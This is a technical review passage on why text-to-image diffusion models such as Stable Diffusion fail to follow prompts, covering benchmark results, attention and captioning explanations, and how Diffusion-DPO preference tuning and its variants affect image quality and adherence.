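Researchers have studied the causes of poor prompt adherence mainly in Stable Diffusion models, whose weights are public and whose early versions were trained on captions that anyone could download. The table gives GenEval scores for five versions. Ghosh and colleagues tested the first three, and Esser and colleagues tested the largest size of the fourth before applying Diffusion-DPO. The last row comes from *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which started reinforcement learning from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

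| Version | Single object | Colours | Two objects | Counting | Attribute binding | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| XL | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 3 (largest) | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 3.5 Medium | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

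The upper rows are out of date, since people now judge more than 90 per cent of Qwen-Image's GenEval images correct, but they still show where failures begin. Every version drew a single object almost without fail, and scores fell once the prompt named a second one. In *TIAM*, Grimal, Le Borgne and colleagues tested this step by generating 64 images for each of 24 kinds of object alone and for each pair of them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded 98 per cent of the time with one object and 41 per cent with two.

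Stable Diffusion XL did even worse on position, scoring 0.15 on GenEval. It drew both objects in 74 per cent of its two-object images, so arranging them at random in one of the benchmark's four directions would score roughly 0.19.

### The failures one by one

The simplest failure is a missing object. For "a photo of a lion and a bear", Stable Diffusion 1.4 left out the bear. When both objects appear, they may swap attributes, as when the same model switched the colours of a blue cat and a yellow car. A colour can also leak into the surroundings. In an example from Grimal and colleagues, a bus is red as requested, but so is the wall it is driving past.

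Models count less accurately as the number of objects rises. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.50 on GenEval's counting prompts, which ask for two to four objects, but only 0.13 when Liu and colleagues raised the number to five or six. Position errors can be systematic. Ghosh and colleagues found that IF-XL, a diffusion model from DeepFloyd, tended to put the first-named object on the left, although their prompts used all four directions equally often.

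Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed on some prompts that reverse the usual roles. Given "horse riding an astronaut", it drew an astronaut on a horse, and given "ball chasing a dog", it drew two dogs. If a prompt contains a negation, the model may draw the excluded thing, such as trees in a park described as having none. Text in the image may be misspelt or reworded.

Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) classify failures more finely in *FineGRAIN*. They sorted users' complaints into 27 types of failure and wrote 25 to 30 prompts to provoke each type. People then judged whether each image showed the failure. The table gives the failure rates, in per cent, for some of the types.

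| Type of prompt | XL | 3.5 Medium | 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour binding | 60 | 7 | 3 |
| Texture binding | 77 | 47 | 37 |
| Shape binding | 97 | 70 | 50 |
| Spatial relations | 90 | 83 | 77 |
| Reversal of a normal relation | 100 | 97 | 93 |
| Negation | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Short text | 100 | 76 | 52 |
| Long text | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Exact counts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of all 27 types | 79 | 69 | 60 |

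The prompts are deliberately hard, so ordinary users would see lower failure rates. With about 30 prompts per type, each rate has a margin of error of up to 18 points, but the differences between rows are much larger. Between XL and 3.5, colour binding went from a common failure to a rare one, while reversed relations hardly improved and negation did not improve at all. Hayes and colleagues tested the models as released, and some may already have had preference tuning.

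The counting result looks inconsistent with GenEval's 0.50 for 3.5 Medium because the two benchmarks use different prompts. A GenEval counting prompt specifies a number for only one kind of object. A typical *FineGRAIN* prompt specifies exactly two red apples and three yellow bananas on a circular plate, with a blurred background, and the whole image fails if either number is wrong.

Stable Diffusion also renders longer text less accurately. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large spelt 92 per cent of three-token phrases correctly (a token is a word or piece of a word), 28 per cent of ten-token phrases and none of the twenty-token phrases. The Medium version spelt 40 per cent of three-token phrases correctly. Its text accuracy of 0.59 in Liu and colleagues' tests is higher because their measure gives partial credit. The measure divides the number of letter edits needed to correct the text by the text's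 length, then subtracts the result from 1, so a ten-letter word with one wrong letter scores 0.9.

### Words that compete for the picture

*Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) calls the missing-object failure catastrophic neglect and traces it to cross-attention. The attention weights at each patch of the image add up to one, so more weight on one word of the prompt leaves less for the others, and a word may get little weight anywhere. If "cat" outweighs "frog" at every patch, no patch receives much information about a frog, and the picture will not contain one. When Stable Diffusion drew a cat and no frog, Chefer and colleagues found that the attention map for "cat" outlined the cat, while the map for "frog" was spread over irrelevant parts of the image.

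Their repair changes the image during generation and leaves the network's weights alone. In the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, the program reads the attention maps and looks up the highest weight that each object word receives at any patch. It first blurs the maps slightly, because a single strong patch may produce only a body part. The word with the lowest peak determines the loss:

$$L = \max_{s \in S}\Bigl(1 - \max_i A_i^{s}\Bigr), \qquad z' = z - \alpha \nabla_z L$$

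Here $S$ is the set of object words, $A_i^s$ is the weight of word $s$ at patch $i$, $z$ is the noisy latent and $\alpha$ is a step size. The program shifts the latent in the direction that raises the weakest word's peak weight, then denoises as usual. At three of the steps, it repeats the shift until every object word's peak weight reaches a minimum, which is 0.05 at the first, 0.5 at the second and 0.8 at the third. The minimum rises gradually because large shifts push the latent outside the range that the network can denoise, which makes the image incoherent.

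Chefer and colleagues showed 65 people sets of images from four methods and asked which set best matched the prompt. Their method won 91 per cent of the votes for pairs of animals and about 77 per cent for prompts with coloured objects, while unmodified Stable Diffusion got between 2 and 14 per cent. Colours improved although the method's loss contains no term for them. Chefer and colleagues explain that the text encoder has already mixed "blue" into the vector for "cat" in "a blue cat", so giving the cat more weight also strengthens its colour.

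Grimal and colleagues provide an independent check, using an object detector. When prompts named two objects, the repair raised the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images containing both from 41 to 64 per cent. Most of the gain came from the object named second, which went from appearing in 60 per cent of images to 75 per cent. The unmodified model's figures also fit the idea that the objects compete. It drew the first object in 80 per cent of images and the second in 60 per cent, so both would appear in 48 per cent if the two were independent, but they appeared together in only 41 per cent.

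On Stable Diffusion 2, however, the same repair added just four points, from 61 to 65 per cent, so most of that model's remaining failures must have a cause the repair doesn't address. Chefer and colleagues say relations such as "riding on" and "beneath" remain unsolved. They also found that images of unusual pairs, such as an elephant and a sombrero, tended to look like paintings.

### How much the text encoder loses

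The first two generations of Stable Diffusion use text encoders from CLIP, which learned to match whole captions with whole images. CLIP can usually match a photograph of a black cat and a white dog with its caption just by detecting a cat, a dog, black and white. Few competing captions describe the same scene with the colours exchanged, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to record which animal is black. CLIP's matching scores show this weakness, since a picture of a cat alone can score highly for "a cat and a dog".

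A comparison by Ghosh and colleagues suggests that the encoder matters. They tested five checkpoints of Stable Diffusion 1, each with more training than the last, and all five scored between 0.41 and 0.44 overall. Version 2.0, with a larger CLIP encoder trained on different data, scored 0.51. Its attribute-binding score rose from 0.06 to 0.15 and its two-object score from 0.38 to 0.50. Version 2.0 also had a new denoising network, so the encoder may not account for all of the improvement.

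The position score barely rose, from 0.04 to 0.06, and even a much stronger text encoder didn't fix the problem. DeepFloyd's IF models use T5-XXL, a large language model encoder trained only on text. Ghosh and colleagues compared three sizes of IF with the same encoder. The attribute binding score rose with model size from 0.14 to 0.35, but the position scores were 0.10, 0.15 and 0.13, no better than that of Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP encoders.

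Stable Diffusion 3 uses two CLIP encoders together with T5-XXL. Esser and colleagues randomly left encoders out during training so that the model could work without some of them. They then removed T5 and had people compare the results with the full model's. The version without T5 won 50 per cent of comparisons on beauty, 46 per cent on following the prompt and 38 per cent on rendering text in the image. T5 therefore added little for most prompts, but it mattered for spelling and for long, detailed descriptions.

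Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, trained small diffusion models from scratch, without a text encoder, on rendered scenes of spheres and cubes. They specified each scene with category codes, such as one for the colour of the sphere and another for the colour of the cube. The models still failed on many combinations that were missing from their training images. Because these failures occurred without any text, a better text encoder can't fix them.

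### Captions that leave out relations

A model can learn "left of" only from captions that mention it. In *Getting it Right*, Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues counted spatial words in the captions of common training sets. In LAION, the web collection behind the early Stable Diffusion models, 0.27 per cent of captions contained "left", 0.16 per cent "above" and 0.05 per cent "below". To build a dataset called SPRIGHT, they then had a vision-language model write new captions for about six million images, with instructions to describe positions and relative sizes. "Left" appeared in 24 per cent of the new captions for LAION images.

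To test the captions, Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 13,500 images, which together with 1,500 validation images made up about 0.25 per cent of the dataset. Training used ordinary captions half of the time and spatial captions the other half. The spatial score on T2I-CompBench rose by 22 per cent, from 0.151 to 0.184, even though people who checked individual sentences from the spatial captions found only 67 per cent of them correct.

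A second benchmark, VISOR, shows where the gain came from. It separates drawing both objects from arranging them correctly once both are there:

$$\underbrace{0.478 \times 0.632}_{\text{before}} = 0.302, \qquad \underbrace{0.536 \times 0.672}_{\text{after}} = 0.360$$

The first factor is the share of images with both objects, and the second is the share of those images with the right arrangement. About two thirds of the improvement came from the first factor. The second remained modest, since randomly placing two objects would satisfy "left of" about half the time. So a good part of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding comes from fewer images missing an object.

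The choice of images mattered even more than the number. Chatterjee and colleagues raised the T2I-CompBench score to 0.213 by fine-tuning on only 444 images, each with more than 18 objects. With 444 images that each had fewer than six objects, the score fell to 0.131, below that of the untuned model. This drop rules out the simplest alternative explanation for the gain, that any extra training on carefully captioned images would have helped.

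OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in 2023 and trained largely on detailed captions written by a model, made recaptioning popular. In the GenEval results that Esser and colleagues list, it scored 0.43 for position, compared with 0.10 for DALL-E 2, and 0.45 for attribute binding, compared with 0.19. Counting did not improve (0.47, compared with 0.49). DALL-E 3 also differed from DALL-E 2 in other ways, so Esser and colleagues' own experiment, which changed only the captions, is better evidence of what recaptioning does. In that experiment, recaptioning improved position and binding, and also raised counting from 33 to 42 per cent and two-object prompts from 41 to 53 per cent. Esser and colleagues kept half of the original captions because a captioning model can name only what it recognises, and a generator trained on its captions alone might forget the rest.

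Better captions therefore repaired part of every multi-object failure in GenEval, though the recaptioned model still failed most of the position tests.

### Rare combinations

Many test prompts describe things that hardly anyone photographs. Ghosh and colleagues used CLIP to retrieve the best-matching real images from LAION for each GenEval prompt, then scored them as if a model had generated them. The retrieved images got 0.89 for single objects, 0.03 for position and 0.00 for attribute binding. The search may have missed some good matches, but photographs of blue cows are rare in any collection. To draw a blue cow, a model has to combine concepts it learned separately.

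Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, measured how well Stable Diffusion 2.1 depicts subject-verb-object triples such as astronaut-ride-horse. They extracted about 50 million different triples from a tenth of the model's training captions. They generated images for about 769 triples, and five people rated how well each image matched its prompt. The ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Among triples whose reverse never occurred in the captions, a tenfold increase in frequency was associated with a 0.31 higher rating. Of the 26 prompts whose triple occurred more than 100 times, 18 succeeded.

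Lovering and Pavlick found that prompts were more likely to fail when they put a word in an unusual role. "Ball chasing a dog" fails because captions almost never describe a ball doing anything, whether or not they also mention dogs chasing balls. The study found no strong evidence that the common order overrides the rare one, which would be an obvious explanation for the astronaut on the horse. When a triple never occurred in its stated order, the frequency of the reverse order had no significant effect. The study only observed correlations, though, and common scenes may be easier to draw for other reasons.

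For evidence about causes, researchers need to control the training data. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, trained diffusion models on pictures of two icons, one above the other, with captions such as "a cup is on top of a vase". They defined the completeness of a position $p$ as the share of all icons $C$ that appear there at least once in the training set:

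$$\text{Completeness}(p) = \frac{\lvert\{c \in C : c \text{ appears in } p\}\rvert}{\lvert C\rvert}$$

When every icon appeared equally often at the top and at the bottom in training, the models arranged unseen pairs perfectly, even if training covered only a small share of the possible pairs. When some icons appeared in only one position, accuracy on unseen pairs never reached 100 per cent, and with few kinds of icon it stayed below 50 per cent. Adding more pairs without filling these gaps helped little. This agrees with the word-role effect in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The text encoder was a small version of T5, so even a small encoder can preserve which icon is on top.

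Jeong and colleagues held out combinations more systematically. They arranged ten colours of sphere and ten colours of cube in a grid and removed one, three, five or eight of its ten diagonals from training, so that the model saw every colour but not every pair. They did the same for colours with counts and colours with positions. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as they removed more. With half of the grid missing, wrong colours were close to the right ones, such as purple shifting towards red or blue, and wrong counts were usually off by one, but position errors were scattered over all directions. The model handled position much less well than in Chang and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because Jeong and colleagues used ten directions instead of two and only ten colours of sphere. Chang and colleagues found that a greater variety of objects makes generalisation easier.

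Rarity in the training data explains counting errors less well. High numbers are rarer than low ones in LAION captions, and Stable Diffusion 3 is worse at them, but skew made little difference when Jeong and colleagues trained one model on equal numbers of scenes with one to ten spheres and another on a skewed mixture like LAION's. Dataset size mattered far more. With 2,000 images, the models memorised them. With 10,000 or 50,000, they could no longer memorise the images and had not yet learned to count, and accuracy dropped sharply. It recovered at 100,000. When each sphere had to sit in its own cell of a fixed layout, accuracy was much higher at every dataset size. High counts seem to be hard mainly because the model must keep many objects apart in one scene.

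### The starting noise

A model can pass or fail on the same prompt depending on the random noise it starts from. Grimal and colleagues used the same 64 starting noises for all 552 ordered pairs of 24 objects and calculated each noise's success rate. If the noise made no difference, these rates would typically differ from the average by about two percentage points. The spread was much wider than that in all six models and set-ups they tested, and larger than the differences between the models' averages. The best noises also did better on kinds of objects that were not used to select them.

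Some noise patterns make two separate objects more likely, whatever the objects are. This fits how diffusion works, since the early steps fix the layout. But the effect isn't inevitable. In Chang and colleagues' models, the starting noise changed accuracy by only about one point. Those models learned from pictures with exactly two icons in fixed places, which left little for the noise to determine. In Stable Diffusion, the noise may determine the layout whenever the prompt affects it only weakly.

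### Missing knowledge and unreliable knowledge

A model could get a position score such as 0.24 by succeeding on every prompt in about a quarter of its attempts, or by always succeeding on about a quarter of the prompts and never on the rest. The difference matters because preference tuning with a KL penalty mostly raises the probability of images the base model can already produce. Tuning is therefore more likely to help in the first case, where the model can already produce a correct image for every prompt but does so unreliably.

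Several of the repairs suggest that the model has the knowledge it needs but uses it unreliably. *Attend-and-Excite* changes no weights, so the knowledge needed for the extra bears and frogs must already have been in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The same is true when a lucky starting noise produces the right image. *RAISE* (2026) checks each image against the requirements of the prompt and revises it until they are met. Without further training, it reached 0.94 on GenEval, including 100 per cent on two-object prompts and 98 per cent on colours. Some of that success is due to the vision-language model and other tools that do the checking, but the generator still had to be able to draw what the prompts required.

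Reversed roles look more like missing knowledge, at least in the older models. If the captions never describe a ball acting on something, a repair has little to bring out. The evidence on position is mixed. The image retrieval and the caption counts suggest a gap in the data, yet training on 444 well-chosen images, far too few to teach spatial relations from nothing, improved the score by 41 per cent.

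Training on more examples can make counting worse. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 1,500 captioned images of counts and positions. The training loss fell for both, but only accuracy on positions rose, while accuracy on counts dropped below that of the untuned model. The loss measures the match over the whole image, and a picture with five cups instead of four can match very closely. Improving counting reliably probably requires a training signal that depends on the number itself, such as a preference pair that differs in the count or a reward from a program that counts the cups.

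## Diffusion-DPO: tuning on general human choices

Few preference pairs isolate a single requirement, such as the number of cups. In the most widely used collection, people picked the image they liked better, for whatever reason. Bram Wallace and colleagues designed Diffusion-DPO to train on such pairs. Later papers use it as their baseline, so several teams have re-tested it on the same models. Preference scores rose in every re-test, but prompt adherence improved much less, and object placement hardly improved.

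### What one click records

The pairs come from version 2 of Pick-a-Pic, the collection of app users' choices used to train PickScore. Users could declare a tie. In *InPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) excluded the ties, about 12 per cent of the comparisons, leaving 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts, or about 14 per prompt. The images came from an early version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model.

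A click records that one person once preferred one image to another for a given prompt, but not why, how strongly, or whether either image was good. One prompt in the collection asks for a cute baby Shiba Inu in Pixar style on a light yellow background. Suppose the winning image has better fur but a white background. The pair then counts as evidence for better fur and, wrongly, for white backgrounds. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, point out that Diffusion-DPO spreads each label evenly over the whole image and all denoising steps, even when a small detail decided the choice.

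People also disagree about which image in a pair is better. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) cites an agreement rate of roughly 70 per cent when people labelled Pick-a-Pic pairs a second time. Random disagreement largely averages out over 850,000 pairs, but a requirement that seldom decides the choice is harder to learn because most pairs carry no information about it.

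### From choices to denoising errors

To turn these choices into a loss, Diffusion-DPO combines two formulas introduced earlier. One is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers image $x^w$ (the winner) to image $x^l$ (the loser) depends only on the difference between their scores, $r(c,x^w)$ and $r(c,x^l)$. The other describes the best model under a KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(x \mid c) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{\,r(c,x)/\beta}}{Z(c)}$$

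Here $Z(c)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it, since it runs over every possible image. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(x \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c).$$

So the ideal model already contains the score: an image's score depends on how much more likely the tuned model makes it than the starting model did. Both images belong to the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels from the difference between their scores. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives a loss that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible:

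$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

This works directly for language models, which assign a probability to every text. A diffusion model doesn't assign one to an image, because the same image can arise along countless denoising paths. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) and *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) explain how Diffusion-DPO gets around this.

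Diffusion-DPO compares the probabilities of whole denoising paths instead of finished images. The probability of a path is a product over its steps, so its logarithm is a sum over steps. Sampling the paths by which the model would have reached a given image is impractical, so training adds random noise to the finished image, as in pretraining. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, Jensen's inequality makes the average loss over single steps an upper bound on the loss for the whole path. Training can therefore lower this bound using one randomly chosen step at a time.

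Each denoising step is a Gaussian distribution centred on the network's prediction. The logarithm of a Gaussian probability is, apart from constants, minus a squared distance. The ratio of probabilities therefore becomes a difference between squared errors. For either image, let

$$d(x) = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2.$$

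This is negative when the tuned model denoises the image better than the frozen copy of the starting model does. The final loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(-k\,[\,d(x^w) - d(x^l)\,]\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $k$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. For each pair, the program adds noise to both images, runs the tuned and the frozen network on each, and compares the four errors. Training lowers the loss by reducing the tuned model's error on the winner, raising its error on the loser, or both. Pairs that the model already separates well have little further influence.

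Researchers set $\beta$ to between 2,000 and 5,000 in these experiments. With a large $\beta$, a tiny difference in errors is enough to make the loss small, which keeps the tuned model close to its starting point. For flow-matching models, the same formula compares errors in predicted velocity instead of predicted noise.

Kim and colleagues object to the use of random noise because the noisy versions of an image in training are not the ones the model would pass through if it generated that image itself. The comparison is therefore only approximate. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, raise the same objection for flow-matching models and instead store the noise from which each image was generated.

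### What changed on Stable Diffusion XL

Xu and colleagues compared the base models with the published Diffusion-DPO versions and with versions that had supervised tuning on the winning images alone.

| Measure | SD 1.5 base | SD 1.5 Diffusion-DPO | SD 1.5 winners only | SDXL base | SDXL Diffusion-DPO | SDXL winners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 20.54 | 20.95 | 21.18 | 21.87 | 22.26 | 21.48 |
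| HPSv2 | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.282 | 0.287 | 0.301 | 0.283 |
| ImageReward | 0.074 | 0.250 | 0.642 | 0.744 | 0.934 | 0.647 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.325 | 5.336 | 5.354 | 5.359 | 5.365 | 5.348 |
| GenEval, overall | 0.438 | 0.459 | 0.488 | 0.578 | 0.592 | 0.546 |
| GenEval, position | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.108 | 0.125 |
| T2I-CompBench, colour | 0.375 | 0.403 | 0.476 | 0.628 | 0.718 | 0.609 |
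| T2I-CompBench, texture | 0.420 | 0.424 | 0.477 | 0.559 | 0.644 | 0.544 |
| T2I-CompBench, spatial | 0.107 | 0.131 | 0.157 | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.189 |

On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO raised all three preference scores. PickScore was trained on human choices from the same source as Diffusion-DPO, so its rise is partly circular, but ImageReward and HPSv2, which were trained on other people's choices, also rose. When Jiang and colleagues compared images prompt by prompt, the Diffusion-DPO image got the higher HPSv2 score on 77.6 per cent of the Pick-a-Pic test prompts and the higher ImageReward score on 65.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues reproduced the gain when they trained SDXL with Diffusion-DPO three more times. ImageReward averaged 0.932 across those runs and barely varied.

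Diffusion-DPO hardly changed the aesthetic predictor's scores in Xu and colleagues' tests. That alone means little, because their predictor gave almost the same score to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and to the much better SDXL. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer gap between the two models, with average aesthetic scores of 5.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.13 for SDXL. By this measure, Diffusion-DPO made the weaker model's pictures more attractive, raising its score by 0.17, but left SDXL's about as they were, with a gain of only 0.01.

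These re-tests give only indirect human evidence about Diffusion-DPO. Sixteen raters preferred the model tuned with ToPO, Xu and colleagues' own method, to base SDXL in 66.0 per cent of comparisons and to the Diffusion-DPO version in 63.3 per cent. If Diffusion-DPO had made a large visible difference, these figures should be further apart.

Prompt adherence improved on some measures, with the largest gain in colour on T2I-CompBench, whose prompts typically give two objects different colours. GenEval's attribute-binding score also rose, from 0.265 to 0.298. The overall GenEval score rose by little more than one point, which could be chance.

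The drop in position is small too, from 51 to 43 passing images out of GenEval's 400 for this category. T2I-CompBench's spatial score rose slightly. The safest reading is that Diffusion-DPO had no effect on position. It made SDXL draw both objects more often, in 84 per cent of GenEval's two-object images, up from 80, which alone should have raised the position score a little.

Xu and colleagues did not test for artifacts, so their comparison leaves open whether Diffusion-DPO reduces the number of deformed hands.

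### Newer base models

Results on newer models are mixed. Fu and colleagues tuned Ovis-U1, an Alibaba model that both generates and edits images, on about 33,000 pairs. Its GenEval score fell from 0.89 to 0.88, a change far smaller than GenEval's own errors. In Esser and colleagues' report, the largest version of Stable Diffusion 3 gained three points overall, but its position score fell too.

### Why position does not improve

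One reason is that PickScore and HPSv2 build on CLIP, whose training does little to teach it to encode which object is on the left. A model can raise these scores with clearer subjects and better colour binding and still put the vase on the wrong side of the cup.

The pairs are another likely reason. A click can teach position only if one image has the right arrangement and the other doesn't. If a model gets a requirement right with probability $p$, the chance that exactly one of two images is right is

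$$2p(1-p).$$

The table applies this to SDXL's GenEval scores from Xu and colleagues. Figures are percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Category | Base SDXL | Pairs with exactly one correct image | Change after Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 41.9 | 49 | +3.1 |
| Attribute binding | 26.5 | 39 | +3.3 |
| Two objects | 79.5 | 33 | +4.8 |
| Colours | 87.2 | 22 | −0.8 |
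| Position | 12.8 | 22 | −2.0 |
| Single object | 99.1 | 2 | −0.3 |

The three categories with the most informative pairs are also the three that improved. For position, both images would be wrong in about three quarters of pairs, so the person would have to choose on other grounds. This estimate is rough because the Pick-a-Pic images came from other models and most of their prompts look nothing like GenEval's. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also fits this pattern less well, because its attribute binding rose by three points from a base of only 6 per cent, where few pairs would have been informative.

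The loss may also have little effect on layout, which the early, noisiest steps determine. Kang and colleagues divided the noise range into ten intervals and, in each, measured the difference in error between the tuned and the reference model on 500 image pairs. These differences, which carry the preference signal, were smallest in the early steps. They then trained more often on early steps, gave them more weight and let the reference model change during training. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the win rate against the base model, averaged over five automatic scores, from 69 to 79 per cent. They did not test whether objects were placed correctly, so the link between the weak early signal and misplaced objects remains a conjecture.

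An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the pairs matter more than the loss. They took 200,000 prompts and made a damaged copy of each by deleting 40 to 70 per cent of its words. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the "preferred" image from the full prompt and the "rejected" one from the damaged copy, so no human judgments were needed. Training on these pairs with the usual Diffusion-DPO loss raised the model's GenEval score from 0.425 to 0.484. The closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5 gained only about 0.02 when trained on human choices. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the first shows that the same loss can improve adherence considerably when the rejected image lacks things the prompt asked for.

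### Copying the winners

A simpler way to use the clicks is to discard the losing images and continue ordinary supervised training on the winners. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this method beat Diffusion-DPO on every measure in Xu and colleagues' comparison. ImageReward rose to 0.642, compared with 0.250 for Diffusion-DPO, and GenEval rose to 0.488, compared with 0.459. Kang and colleagues also found that supervised tuning did better, with an average win rate over the base model of 77 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for Diffusion-DPO.

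On SDXL, the same training lowered scores. ImageReward fell from 0.744 to 0.647 and GenEval from 0.578 to 0.546. The share of two-object images that passed fell from 80 to 73 per cent, and the share of correct counts from 42 to 36 per cent. Fu and colleagues found that the aesthetic score fell from 6.13 to 5.97.

Supervised tuning on the winning Pick-a-Pic images improves Stable Diffusion 1.5 but worsens SDXL. *InPO* (Lu et al.), drawing on the original Diffusion-DPO work, attributes this to how good the training images are relative to the model's own. Supervised tuning pulls a model towards the images it copies, and the Pick-a-Pic images are better than those Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces but worse than those SDXL produces.

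A comparison can still help the stronger model. If the winner scores 6 and the loser 5, the pair shows which direction is better, even though SDXL already makes better images than either. This fits the table, where Diffusion-DPO improved SDXL's preference scores and copying lowered them.

Results from Jiang and colleagues on another dataset, HPDv3, support the same conclusion. They trained SDXL with Diffusion-DPO once on the full dataset, whose images vary widely in quality, and once on a subset of real photographs and images from stronger generators. Training on the full dataset raised ImageReward more, from 0.658 to 0.918, compared with 0.823 for the better-looking subset. The full dataset also contained more pairs, which may account for some of the difference.

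Lu and colleagues therefore recommend supervised tuning on the winners before preference tuning for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but recommend skipping this step for SDXL. It would presumably harm newer models even more, because the images they generate are further ahead of Pick-a-Pic's in quality.

### When both images get worse

Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two errors, a model can lower the loss without getting better at anything. In the following example, the frozen model has an error of 0.50 on both images.

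| | Error on winner | Error on loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Update A | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Update B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Update A improves the model on the preferred image. Update B makes it worse on both images, yet produces a larger margin and so a lower loss. Updates like B are easy to find because a pretrained network is already close to the lowest error it can reach on the preferred image, whereas its error on the rejected image can grow without limit. The model also uses the same weights for both images, which share a prompt and often look similar, so an update that worsens its prediction for one tends to worsen its prediction for the other.

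Fu and colleagues observed this when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The margin grew as intended, but the errors on both winners and losers rose. With longer training, the PickScore and HPSv2 scores first improved, then levelled off or fell, and the tuning introduced oversaturation and texture artifacts.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced the problem in a much simpler setting. They trained a small diffusion model on points in eight clusters, labelled four clusters good and four bad, and applied Diffusion-DPO. After long training, the model's samples collapsed onto part of the good region. They report that the probabilities of good and bad points both fell at large values of $\beta$.

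### Protecting the winner

The remedy in *Diffusion-SDPO* is to limit the loser's influence on each update. Let $L^w$ and $L^l$ be the errors on the winner and the loser relative to the frozen model, and let $\lambda$ be the weight on the loser. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights of the network by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(\nabla L^w - \lambda \nabla L^l),$$

which changes the winner's error by approximately

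$$\Delta L^w \approx -\eta\left(\lVert\nabla L^w\rVert^2 - \lambda\,\nabla L^w\cdot\nabla L^l\right).$$

The product $\nabla L^w\cdot\nabla L^l$ is positive when raising the error on the loser would also raise it on the winner. In that case, the winner's error doesn't increase as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{\lVert\nabla L^w\rVert^2}{\nabla L^w\cdot\nabla L^l}.$$

For example, if the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 2, the loser's weight can be at most one half, because at full weight the step would make the winner worse. If the product is zero or negative, the loser can keep its full weight without harming the winner.

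Computing these gradients for every weight in the network raised the time per training step from 183 to 314 seconds. Fu and colleagues therefore use the gradients $g^w$ and $g^l$ with respect to the network's output, which the program has to compute anyway:

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert g^w\rVert^2}{g^w\cdot g^l}$$

They limit the result to between 0 and 1, and a step then takes 184 seconds. The safety margin $\mu$, which they set to 0.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 for SDXL, makes up for the approximation. The exact version guarantees only that a sufficiently small step won't raise the winner's error, and the approximate version relies on a well-chosen $\mu$.

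With this limit in place, the winner's error fell early in training and stayed low. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward rose to 0.621, compared with 0.171 for ordinary Diffusion-DPO, and the aesthetic score rose to 5.87, against 5.66. Reducing the loser's weight by a constant amount produced about 70 per cent of the gain in HPSv2, and adjusting the weight at every step produced the rest.

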